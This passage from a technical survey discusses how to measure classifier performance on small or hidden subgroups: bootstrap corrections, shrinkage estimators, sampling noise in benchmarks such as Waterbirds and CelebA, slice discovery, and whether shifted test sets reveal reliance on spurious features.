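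$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_k^*) = \frac{2A_k(1-A_k)}{n_k} - \frac{A_k(1-A_k)}{n_k^2}$$

This is nearly twice the original sampling variance, so the correction above removes only about half of the noise. The "double-corrected" estimator subtracts the whole amount from each bootstrap result.

Lum and colleagues simulated 5,000 people in 100 groups, either with a true accuracy of 80% in every group or with true accuracies from 10% to 90%. They counted how often a 95% bootstrap interval contained the true variance:

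| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

The smallest groups in these simulations had 10 people. In a group of one person, measured accuracy is either 0% or 100%, so the estimated standard error is zero and neither correction subtracts anything. The method therefore fails for the tiniest groups, where noise is greatest.

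The choice of estimator changed the conclusion on real data. The researchers trained a model on Adult, 48,842 census records from 1994, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They divided the test set into five racial groups, the smallest with 0.9% of the people, and eight age groups, the smallest with 0.1%. Among other scores, they measured the true positive rate, the share of high earners that the model identified. Using uncorrected intervals, they would have concluded with high confidence that this rate differed between racial groups and between age groups. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so the data were also compatible with no difference.

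The uncorrected result is weak evidence of a real difference between groups. A variance can't be negative, and resampled groups almost never have exactly equal scores, so an uncorrected interval will nearly always exclude zero. But the corrected result doesn't show that the model treats the groups equally, because some groups have so few people that a substantial difference could go undetected.

### Borrowing strength across groups

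We can also reduce the noise by using the other groups to estimate the accuracy on a small one. The simplest version, empirical Bayes, moves each group's measured accuracy towards the overall mean $m$:

$$\tilde A_g = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma_g^2}\,(\hat A_g - m)$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies and $\sigma_g$ is the group's standard error. Suppose the mean is 90%, $\tau$ is 3 points and a group's measured accuracy is 76%. If the group has 25 examples, its standard error is about 6 points and the estimate rises to 87.2%. If it has 400 examples, its standard error is about 1.5 points and the estimate rises only to 78.8%.

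Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, also use what the groups have in common. For example, older Hispanic women share an age group, an ethnicity and a gender with other patients. The method predicts each group's score from these attributes, from other information such as earlier hospital visits, and from a separate term for each group. It fits the coefficients $\theta$ by minimising

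$$\sum_g \frac{1}{\sigma_g^2}\left(\theta_0 + \theta\cdot\phi_g - \hat A_g\right)^2 + \lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1$$

where $\phi_g$ lists the group's features and $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. With $\lambda = 0$, the separate terms reproduce every group's measured score. With a very large $\lambda$, all groups get the same weighted average. The researchers choose a value by cross-validation, which tests each candidate on data not used to fit the coefficients.

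They tested the method on a model that predicts whether a diabetes patient will return to hospital within 30 days. They treated 73,988 admissions as the whole population, so that they knew each group's true score, and repeatedly drew test sets of 5,000 from it. Four racial or ethnic categories, four age ranges and two genders made 32 groups. Eight of these had fewer than 10 patients in a test set, and nearly half had fewer than 25. Structured regression was much more accurate than measuring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Empirical Bayes and a related classical method, the James–Stein estimator, did about as well as structured regression overall.

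Structured regression also gave intervals up to 20% narrower than the standard ones, and they contained the true value about as often as they should. But that coverage rate is an average over all groups, so it doesn't show that the worst group's interval is reliable.

*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea. It treats a group's true score as a sum of random effects: one that all groups share, one for each attribute value, such as being female or over 64, and one for each combination of values. It then finds the most probable set of true scores given the measured ones, so estimates for large groups stay close to their measured scores and estimates for small groups move further. The researchers choose the sizes of the effects using Stein's unbiased risk estimate, a formula that predicts the error of the result from the same data, so they don't need to set any data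 aside.

*SureMap* compares its method with structured regression, a James–Stein estimator, measuring each group separately, and using a single average for all groups. Its method had the lowest error on diabetes records and on income predictions by the older language model Llama-3-70B, with the largest gains on small groups. On speech recognition, it did about as well as the James–Stein estimator. The single average was best overall on speech when data were extremely scarce, but did badly on small groups.

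A second version combines results from several users of the same model. In a test on 50 US states and territories, using a tenth of the data, it typically halved the error of separate measurements and improved the estimates in all but two places.

These gains come at the cost of bias. Khodak and colleagues warn that their estimates lean towards smaller disparities and could make a model look fairer than it is. This matters a great deal for WGA. Suppose that 20 groups of 25 examples have a mean true accuracy of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 points. The expected lowest values are:

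| Value | Expected minimum |
|---|---|
| True accuracy | 84.4% |
| Measured accuracy | 77.5% |
| Empirical Bayes estimate | 87.5% |

The empirical Bayes estimates are closer to the truth for most groups, but their minimum is about 3 points too high. Neither the structured regression tests nor the *SureMap* tests measured the error of the minimum.

Spurious features add another difficulty because a model's reliance on them shows up in combinations of label and feature. In the worked example, if we weight the groups equally and fit only one effect for bird type and one for background, the estimated accuracy for waterbirds on land is 77.5% instead of 65%. Both methods include separate terms for combinations but shrink them when data are scarce. Adding a feature that marks each example as aligned or conflicting would let the groups share information about the effect we want to measure.

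### Bootstrapping the worst case

Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, used a bootstrap to put intervals around worst-case scores. They compared standard training with Group DRO and other methods for predicting outcomes such as death in hospital, with patients grouped by age, sex, or race and ethnicity. For each training method, they had five models, each trained with a different fifth of the training data held out. Their procedure has five steps:

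1. Draw 1,000 samples with replacement from the test patients, keeping the number of patients with each combination of outcome and group fixed.
2. On each sample, calculate every model's score for each group.
3. Take the worst of these group scores. The worst group may differ from one sample to the next.
4. Pool the results from all samples and all five models, and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles as the ends of the interval.
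5. To compare two training methods, calculate the difference between their scores on the same sample, and take the quantiles of those differences.

Step 3 accounts for uncertainty about which group is worst. An interval around the score of the group that did worst on the original test set would ignore that uncertainty. Step 5 removes some of the noise from comparisons between methods, because an unusually hard sample affects both.

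The procedure doesn't correct the downward bias, and resampling makes it worse. In the example with 20 groups of 50 and a true accuracy of 90% in every group, the expected minimum is 82% on the test set but about 79% on a bootstrap sample. The upper end of the interval would typically be around 84%, so the interval would exclude the true value of 90%. Step 5 doesn't solve this, because the bias differs between a method with one clearly worst group and a method with several equally good groups.

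The intervals also show that the number of patients can be a poor guide to precision. With standard training, the model that predicted death in hospital had an AUROC of 0.73 both for patients aged 18 to 29 and for those aged 75 to 89, but the interval was 0.64 to 0.80 for the younger group and 0.70 to 0.75 for the older one. The full dataset had 24,638 younger patients, but only 0.69% of them died, so a test set with a quarter of the data would contain about 43 deaths, compared with about 360 in the older group. AUROC compares patients who died with patients who survived, so the rarer outcome limits its precision.

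With few exceptions, the methods did no better than standard training. Pfohl and colleagues note that they may have missed some differences because of small groups and rare outcomes, so this result is weaker evidence against the methods where the intervals are wide.

### Test samples and training runs

A worst-group score can change if the test set contains different examples or if the model is trained again. Bootstrapping the test set for one fixed model measures only the variation from the choice of examples, while training several models and testing them on the same examples measures mainly the variation from training. Pfohl and colleagues pooled bootstrap samples across five models, so their intervals include both sources of variation but don't show how much each contributes.

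An average over training runs can still carry sampling noise from a small test group. Suppose that models from five training runs on CelebA correctly classify 86%, 87%, 88%, 89% and 90% of the 180 blond men in the test set. The mean is 88%, and its standard error from the variation between runs is 0.7 points. But the standard error from testing on only 180 photographs is about 2.4 points for each run. If the models tend to fail on the same photographs, averaging the runs barely reduces this second error, even with a hundred more runs.

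To separate the two, we can report each run's score on the full test set and bootstrap the test set separately for each run. It also helps to say whether we averaged over runs before or after taking the minimum over groups. Suppose one run has accuracies of 85% and 91% on two groups, and another has 91% and 85%. The average worst-group accuracy is 85%, but the minimum of the groups' average accuracies is 88%.

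Repeated measurements of the same person cause a similar problem. Herlihy and colleagues studied speech recognition on 4,282 recordings from 105 speakers. When they treated the recordings as independent, they found strong evidence that race and gender had a combined effect on errors beyond their separate effects. That evidence disappeared, and the intervals became much wider, when they first averaged each speaker's results.

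### What the usual benchmarks can support

The smallest test group usually limits what we can conclude from a benchmark. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, use a standard formula for the number of examples needed to detect a difference between two error rates, $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$:

$$N = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{z_\alpha + z_\beta}{\arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_1} - \arcsin\sqrt{\varepsilon_2}}\right)^2$$

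The constants $z_\alpha$ and $z_\beta$ depend on how much risk of a false alarm or a missed difference we accept. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues propose $N$ as a measure of bias, since a larger disparity takes fewer examples to detect. In one face-recognition example, detecting a 14.8-point difference between women and men requires 154 examples of each, while detecting a 0.33-point difference requires 88,612.

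The formula also gives the smallest difference we can reliably detect with a test group of a given size. The table uses group sizes from *Mind the GAP* and assumes that the higher accuracy is 90%. The fourth column gives this difference for two separate samples of the given size, using a one-sided 5% test with a 90% chance of detection. The last column gives the smallest difference that could be significant in a two-sided 5% test when two models are tested on the same examples.

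| Benchmark and smallest test group | Examples | 95% margin | Detectable difference, separate samples | Smallest significant difference, same examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, blond men | 180 | ± 4.4 points | 11.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds on either background | 642 | ± 2.3 points | 5.4 points | 0.9 points |
| MultiNLI, entailment with a negation word | 886 | ± 2.0 points | 4.5 points | 0.7 points |

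Testing both models on the same examples helps because only the examples on which they disagree provide evidence about which is better. The last column shows the most favourable case, in which the models disagree on six examples and the same model is right on all six. If they also disagreed on other examples, with each model right on some of them, the difference would have to be larger.

The designs of two of these test sets reduce the noise. Sagawa and colleagues put 30% of the MultiNLI data in the test set instead of the usual 5% to measure rare groups more accurately. A 5% test set would have had only about 148 examples in the smallest group. If the Waterbirds test set had the same proportions as the training set, it would contain about 68 waterbirds on land instead of 642. Some researchers use a validation set with the training set's proportions. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious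 Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists one with only 13 images in the smallest group. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would get all 13 right about a quarter of the time.

The largest differences reported for these benchmarks, such as Group DRO's gains of 11 to 41 points in the wider search by Sagawa and colleagues, are far too large to be sampling noise. But in their first MultiNLI experiment, Group DRO improved WGA by only 0.7 points, which is too little to support a conclusion from one pair of models. On CelebA, the penalty tested in *BiasFlow* raised Group DRO's WGA by 1.7 points. If blond men were the worst group both with and without the penalty, that gain amounts to about three more photographs classified correctly.

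Sampling noise can even make it unclear which group is worst. Le and colleagues' Group DRO model did 2 points better on CelebA's blond men than on its non-blond women. The margin of error is less than 1 point for non-blond women, who appear in thousands of the photographs, but 4.6 points for blond men, so blond men could still be the model's true worst group.

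## What happens when group labels are missing or incomplete?

Worst-group accuracy (WGA) can reveal a model's reliance on a feature only if someone has labelled that feature. Suppose we test a bird classifier on photographs with labelled backgrounds, and don't notice that every photograph carries a photo agency's logo. One agency supplied most of the waterbirds and another most of the landbirds, so the logo points to the right label in 90% of the images. The classifier relies on the logo and ignores the background, with the same results for both types of bird:

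| Background | Logo points to the right label | Logo points to the wrong label | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 98% | 18% | 90% |
| Land | 98% | 18% | 90% |

All four labelled groups have an accuracy of 90%, so WGA is 90% and the accuracy gap for backgrounds is zero. If we labelled the logos too, there would be eight groups and WGA would be 18%.

Accuracy on a labelled group is a weighted mean of the accuracies on its parts. If a hidden part makes up a share $w$ of the group, and the model gets everything else in the group right, the hidden part has the lowest accuracy it can have:

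$$A_{\text{hidden}} \;\geq\; \frac{A_g - (1-w)}{w}$$

If a model has 90% accuracy on a group, its accuracy on a hidden tenth of that group could be as low as 0%. With 97% accuracy on the group, it could still be as low as 70% on the hidden tenth.

### Two spurious features at once

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built the UrbanCars dataset to study models that can rely on two spurious features. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and the accompanying object are also either urban or country. In the training set, the background and the object each match the car 95% of the time, independently of each other. According to *GRIT* (2025), each type of car therefore has 3,610 training images in which both match, 190 in which only the background conflicts, 190 in which only the object conflicts, and 10 in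 which both conflict. The test set has 125 images in each of the eight groups.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues argue that WGA is not enough here because it mostly reflects the images in which both features conflict. They instead report three accuracy gaps, one each for images in which only the background conflicts, only the object conflicts, or both do. Each gap is the model's average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, minus its accuracy on those images. The table compares standard training with Group DRO, which is given labels for one or both features.

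| Training | Average accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both features labelled | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, only background labelled | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, only object labelled | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |

With standard training, the joint gap is far larger than the other two combined. A plausible explanation is that the car's shape outweighs one misleading feature but not two. A test with only background labels could miss most of this problem. If the objects matched the cars 95% of the time, as in training, measured accuracy on conflicting backgrounds would be about 80%, even though accuracy is only 28% when the object conflicts too.

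Group DRO with background labels shrank the background gap but more than doubled the object gap, and object labels had the opposite effect. All four methods tested with labels for only one feature increased reliance on the other. Worst-group accuracy could hide this trade-off even if we knew all eight groups. With background labels, accuracy on images in which both features conflict rose from 28.4% to 39.5%, which looks like an improvement even though the object gap grew.

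Methods that infer the groups had a similar problem. They typically use the predictions of a partly trained model to guess which examples conflict. After one pass through the data, the model's predictions matched the background in 83% of validation images and the object in 61%. After two passes, both figures were roughly 71%. EIIL, one of these methods, had a background gap of 4.2 points and an object gap of 24.7 points when it used the model trained for one pass. When it used the model trained for two passes, the background gap was 21.5 points and the object gap was 6.8 points.

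*Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features* (Joshi, Xue and colleagues, 2023) later showed that the trade-off can be avoided. For each method, the team tried 16 combinations of settings and chose the one with the highest WGA on validation images labelled for both features. This raised WGA on UrbanCars by 23% on average. EIIL reached a WGA of 78.9% with an average accuracy of 90.2%, so none of its three gaps could exceed about 11 points. But nobody would have validation labels for a feature they hadn't noticed.

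### An unlabelled watermark in ImageNet

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found an unlabelled spurious feature in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the centre, but no validation images of cartons do. ResNet-50 classified 48% of the validation cartons correctly, compared with 76% of all validation images. To test for reliance on the watermark, they added a similar one to every validation image. Across the models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, average accuracy fell by 10.7 points, while accuracy on cartons rose by 26.7 points. ResNet-50's accuracy fell 26.7 points overall and rose 40 points on cartons.

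The rise in accuracy on cartons is better evidence that the model relies on the mark than the overall drop in accuracy is. A mark across the centre can lower accuracy simply by covering the object. The probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" rose by only 7.6 points on average, so most of its new mistakes were probably other labels. But covering the object can't explain why the model recognised more cartons. The evidence about CLIP is weaker, because ImageNet has only 50 validation images per class, and CLIP's rise of 12 to 16 points on cartons amounts to six to eight images.

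### Does WGA improve as models grow?

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, from July 2026, compares 194 public models that match images to texts and have 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. None had extra training for the test tasks. For each image, a model chose the closest description, such as "a photo of a sedan car". The table shows rank correlations, which are 1 if two quantities put the models in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated.

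| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA WGA | UrbanCars WGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size was almost unrelated to WGA on UrbanCars, but someone who tested only on CelebA, which has one labelled spurious feature, might conclude that larger models are more robust. ImageNet accuracy also predicted WGA on UrbanCars poorly. Two models with ImageNet accuracies of 83.0% and 83.1% had WGAs of 31.2% and 86.4%.

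Larger models also tend to differ in other ways, so the researchers took 11 sets of models that differed only in size and compared every pair within each set. The larger model was better in 25 of 26 pairs on ImageNet, 10 of 26 on CelebA and 12 of 26 on UrbanCars. They conclude that scaling reduces worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars because the average change was a loss of 4.2 points, but the pairs split almost evenly, which is weak support for a general effect. In all five sets of SigLIP models, which share a training dataset, the largest model scored 5 to 32 points lower than the smallest. Among the other six sets, the largest model scored 6 to 8 points higher in four, the same in one and 46 points lower in one. The harm may therefore be specific to certain models.

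The number of spurious features may not explain the weak correlation on UrbanCars either. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for images where both features matched the car, 0.49 when only the background conflicted, 0.25 when only the object conflicted and 0.16 when both did. Misleading objects seem to matter more than the number of conflicts. The wording of the descriptions also matters. With a different set of descriptions, the correlation between model size and WGA rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The correlation between training dataset size and WGA was more stable, at 0.41 and 0.49.

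### More groups

Joshi and colleagues compared standard training and eight methods of improving WGA on datasets with up to 16 groups. They made two of the datasets. SpuCoAnimals combines landbirds and waterbirds with small dogs, which usually appear indoors, and big dogs, which usually appear outdoors. SpuCoSun has four types of place, such as recreational and residential, and four types of added object, such as sports equipment and fruit. The table shows the results for PDE, which trains first on a small balanced set and then gradually adds the remaining data.

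| Dataset | Classes | Groups | Average accuracy | WGA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 2 | 4 | 92.4% | 90.3% | 2.1 |
| CelebA | 2 | 4 | 92.0% | 91.0% | 1.0 |
| UrbanCars | 2 | 8 | 92.2% | 84.3% | 7.9 |
| SpuCoAnimals | 4 | 8 | 78.7% | 70.1% | 8.6 |
| SpuCoSun | 4 | 16 | 77.7% | 67.6% | 10.1 |

The average difference across all methods was at most 5 points with four groups, nearly 10 with eight and 18 with sixteen. Joshi and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the difficulty of finding settings that work for many weak groups at once. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't controlled, because changing the number of groups also changes other properties of the data.

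Sampling noise probably explains part of the gap between PDE's worst-group accuracy (WGA) and its average accuracy. If PDE were equally accurate on every group, we would still expect its measured WGA to be about 3.4 points below its average accuracy on UrbanCars and 4.6 points below on SpuCoSun.

### Noisy group labels

If nobody has labelled a feature, we could train a detector to label it, but even a good detector can put many wrong images in a small group. Suppose we have test images in the proportions of the Waterbirds training set, and the detector gets 2% of backgrounds wrong. It would correctly mark 55 of the 56 waterbirds on land, but it would also mark 21 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water as on land. About 28% of the images labelled as waterbirds on land would then come from the easier group, waterbirds on water. With the accuracies from the worked example, 65% on land and 96% on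 water, the measured accuracy would be 74% instead of 65%. Errors in the feature labels tend to make WGA too high in this way, whereas wrong class labels can make it too low, as in CelebA.

Inferred labels can also harm training. Joshi and colleagues made two versions of SpuCoSun that differ only in the variety of the spurious objects. For example, the sports equipment is always a golf ball in one version, but can be a golf ball, basketball or tennis ball in the other. Models take longer to learn varied objects, so a partly trained model relies on them less and its mistakes are less useful for inferring the groups. Methods that infer groups therefore put more minority examples in the majority groups. JTT, which gives extra weight to the early model's mistakes, had a WGA of 63.5% with uniform objects and 55.8% with varied ones. EIIL performed about equally well on both, at 64.4% and 65.9%.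 The test labels were correct for both versions, so JTT's drop came from worse training rather than mismeasurement.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* also reports that WGA was generally lower with group labels from SpRAy than with the true labels. SpRAy clusters heatmaps of the image regions that a model relied on. Some results fluctuated widely, probably because the validation sets had only two examples of each minority group, so measured accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

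Errors in the class labels move examples between groups too. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) introduces a test in which up to 60% of the labels in minority groups are wrong and all other labels are unchanged. At 60% in Waterbirds, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land would be labeled "landbird". They would look like aligned examples, so a method that gives more weight to rare groups would miss them.

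### Searching for hidden groups

All these tests require someone to name the features first. The spurious gap requires less labelling, but people still have to recognise each feature. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) criticises UrbanCars and similar benchmarks for assuming that the features are known in advance. The best vision-language model at the time scored only 37.9% on the paper's own broader collection of spurious correlations.

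Slice discovery methods search for the groups automatically. *Domino* (2022) requires that the model do worse on a discovered group and that the group's members have something recognisable in common. To test such a method, researchers usually hide the labels of known groups and check whether the method finds those groups. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses a score that counts how many of the ten most typical examples of each discovered group belong to a given known group, then averages the highest counts for each known group. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) objects that such tests only show whether a method can find errors that people already know about.

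Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, tried slice discovery on a real medical task. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts in 223,228 chest X-rays with unusually detailed patient records, and then followed four steps:

1. Use CLIP to turn each X-ray into a list of numbers $z$, and record the model's prediction $\hat y$.
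2. On the validation images, fit 15 clusters $S_j$ that make these values as probable as possible:

$$\sum_i \log \sum_{j=1}^{15} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(\hat y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

3. Assign each image in a separate test set to one of the clusters. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much the predictions count relative to the images' appearance.
4. Compare the model's performance on each group with its performance on all other test images, with a stricter threshold for significance because there are many comparisons.

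The original *Domino* also uses the true labels to form clusters. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues left out the labels so that a hospital could assign new patients to groups before knowing the diagnosis. The table compares the discovered groups with groups from the patient records, such as women or people over 60. Sensitivity is the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected.

| | 15 discovered groups | 17 recorded groups |
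|---|---|---|
| Range of accuracy | 61–92% | 80–94% |
| Range of sensitivity | 10–98% | 39–60% |
| Groups with a significant difference in accuracy | 11 | 8 |
| Groups with a significant difference in sensitivity | 7 | 6 |

The wider ranges overstate what the search found, because the clusters depend partly on the model's predictions. In the group with the lowest accuracy, the model predicted an enlarged heart for almost every patient. Its sensitivity there was 98%, but it correctly cleared only 2% of the patients without the condition. Since 61% of the group had an enlarged heart, the model's 61% accuracy mainly reflects how often its positive predictions were right. Grouping patients by prediction will produce extreme sensitivities even if the patients have nothing else in common.

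Other groups did correspond to recognisable patients or images. To describe a group, the researchers compared how often each recorded attribute occurred inside and outside it, using Cohen's $h$:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{in}}} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_{\text{out}}}$$

They kept significant differences of at least 0.3, which is roughly the difference between a group that is 70% men and a rate of 55% elsewhere. One group contained mostly men with a high body mass index, and the model detected only 10% of their enlarged hearts. Another, with an accuracy of 76%, contained many patients with pacemakers. Some groups had no clear explanation. Two groups of side-view X-rays had similar profiles but differed by 6 points in accuracy, perhaps because of a feature that nobody had recorded.

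To test the search against known answers, the researchers added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines. Each appeared in 80% of the positive training images and 20% of the negative ones. The search separated all four combinations of marks without using their labels. An analysis that accounted only for the lines missed the much larger gaps caused by the tag. However, real features are often subtler than these marks.

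The researchers also used Group DRO to improve the original model's performance on the pacemaker group. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies on patients with and without an enlarged heart, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. But pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images, so the 3.2-point increase could easily be due to chance. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the choice of groups can determine whether such methods succeed or fail, so a discovered group with low accuracy is not automatically a good target for retraining.

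### Confirming a group on new data

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues formed the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another. Using separate images matters even more when a method searches for errors directly, because it will find groups that look bad by chance. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on every kind of image, and we check 200 candidate groups of 50 images each. If the groups don't overlap, the model's measured accuracy on the worst one will average about 77%. Its expected accuracy on new images of the same kind is still 90%.

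The new test requires a rule for assigning new images to the group, such as a cluster or a description. A list of misclassified images isn't enough, because it doesn't show which new images belong in the group.

We can also keep the same data and correct for having searched many groups. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), an early slice discovery paper, compares several corrections that limit false alarms. The strictest, Bonferroni, divides the significance threshold by the number of groups. With this correction, a group of 50 images in the example would need a measured accuracy of 70% or less to count as significantly below 90%. We would detect a group whose true accuracy was 80% only 6% of the time, compared with 56% if we had chosen that group beforehand and tested it alone on 50 new images.

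*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) scores its tests by the share of flagged groups that are false alarms and the share of truly bad groups that are missed. Its simulation has 1,000 observations in 26 groups, or about 38 per group. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) instead calculates confidence bounds that hold for every group in a collection at once. An auditor can then pick a group after seeing the results, as long as it belongs to a collection specified in advance, such as all age ranges. These bounds have to be wider than bounds for a single group.

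Fresh data can confirm that a model does badly on a discovered group without confirming that we have described the group correctly. If many of the misclassified waterbirds in a cluster are standing on bamboo, we might blame the bamboo, even though the model may recognise most other waterbirds on bamboo. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that models that do badly on a discovered group often don't do badly on all the examples that fit its description. To test the bamboo explanation, we would need to measure accuracy on new photographs of waterbirds on bamboo, collected without regard to the cluster or the model's predictions.

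## Which shifted test sets can reveal reliance at all?

When group labels are unavailable, a common way to check a model is to test it on data from another source, such as a different hospital or camera. A drop in accuracy on such a shifted test set may come from reliance on a spurious feature. But the feature may also predict the label in the new data, in which case models that use it will score higher.

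### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on familiar data (new examples from the same source as the training data) and on shifted data. Models that did better on one generally did better on the other, and the correlation was strong for variants of two standard photograph collections, for satellite images and for wildlife photographs. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, call this useful for choosing a model, since the best model on familiar data will probably be the best on shifted data too.

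Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define the pattern as follows. For some number $a$ and a small $\epsilon$, every model $f$ satisfies

$$\left|\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{familiar}}(f)\big) - a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f)\big)\right| \leq \epsilon$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This spreads out accuracies near 100%, where a small difference can represent a large improvement. If $a$ is positive, models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data. In practice, Salaudeen and colleagues correlate the transformed accuracies. They call the relationship accuracy on the line when the correlation is above 0.3 and accuracy on the inverse line when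 it is below −0.3.

Some researchers read accuracy on the line as evidence that spurious features do little harm. If these features did much harm, models that used them to gain accuracy on familiar data should fall behind on shifted data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reported an earlier result that supports the same view. On DomainBed, its collection of seven datasets, carefully implemented standard training did as well as methods designed for shifted data.

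### When a shift penalises reliance

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* instead argues from the same pattern that most of these test sets contain no harmful change in the spurious features, and calls them misspecified for measuring robustness to such features. The paper also derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance. An earlier workshop paper, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo's *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), states one such condition in words: in the shifted data, the spurious feature's correlation with the label must be reversed, or its signal must be weak enough relative to its noise.

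A simplified example with two features shows why "weak enough" matters. The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the core feature and the spurious feature each equal the label plus independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of the core feature is right 84.1% of the time. The best possible rule for the training data uses the sign of the two features' sum, and is right 92.1% of the time.

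In the shifted data, let the spurious number equal $k\,y$ plus the same noise. The first classifier's accuracy doesn't change. The second classifier's accuracy is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1+k}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

| Link in the shifted data | Core feature only | Both features |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (k = 1) | 84.1% | 92.1% |
| Half as strong (k = 0.5) | 84.1% | 85.6% |
| Absent (k = 0) | 84.1% | 76.0% |
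| Reversed (k = −1) | 84.1% | 50.0% |

The second classifier falls behind only when $k$ is below 0.41. If the link halves, its accuracy drops by 6.5 points, but it still ranks first on the test set. With $k$ = 1, it can also fall behind if the spurious number's noise exceeds 1.73 times its original level.

The threshold also depends on how strong the spurious feature was in training. If its signal-to-noise ratio was $b$ and the core feature's was $a$, the best rule for the training data falls behind when

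$$k < \frac{a}{a + \sqrt{a^2 + b^2}}$$

This threshold is always less than one half. It is 0.31 if the spurious feature was twice as strong as the core feature. The more useful a spurious feature was in training, the more its link with the label has to weaken before using it lowers a model's score on a test set.

According to the misspecification paper, accuracy on the line disappears when the paper's conditions hold. Whether it disappears in a particular experiment also depends on which models the researchers compare. Suppose the link is absent ($k$ = 0), and all the models weigh the two features equally but some have more noise in their calculations. The original version scores 92.1% on familiar data and 76.0% on shifted data, and a version with twice as much noise scores 76.0% and 63.8%. These models show accuracy on the line, even though they all do worse on the shifted data than the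 classifier that uses only the core feature. The pattern would reverse in a collection of models that differed only in how much they used the spurious feature. Accuracy on the line is therefore a reason to suspect a test set, but it doesn't prove that models can rely on spurious features without losing accuracy on that set. Salaudeen and colleagues cite 2023 work by Damien Teney and others in which more varied collections of models showed different patterns on some real datasets.

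### Which benchmarks meet the condition

The misspecification paper found that most of the DomainBed and WILDS datasets it checked show accuracy on the line. Unlike the benchmark requirements that Bell and colleagues propose, this check needs no group labels, only many trained models.

Coloured digits can be designed to meet the condition. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a version of ColoredMNIST with three sources of data, called +90%, +80% and −90%. The correlation between colour and label has the same direction in the first two and is reversed in the third. Existing training methods kept high accuracy in the first two and did poorly in the third. Adding a +70% source didn't help much, but adding a −80% source instead brought the worst source's accuracy much closer to the median. So a test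 set that reverses the correlation may no longer expose reliance if the training data already contain a similar reversal.

Real datasets with such reversals are harder to find. The misspecification paper suggests looking for natural interventions, events such as a pandemic that change many relationships in the data at once. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article about the paper, gives a medical example. In one set of X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors had inserted after the diagnosis. A model that relied on detecting the tube would still do well at a second hospital that also X-rayed its patients after treatment. It would do worse on X-rays taken before treatment, which are also the ones most useful for diagnosis.

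The article also reports a recommendation not to average results over datasets. If a method relies more on spurious features, and so gains 3 points on each of four misspecified benchmarks but loses 10 points on the only benchmark that penalises this reliance, its average still rises by 0.4 points.

### Subsets where the relation reverses

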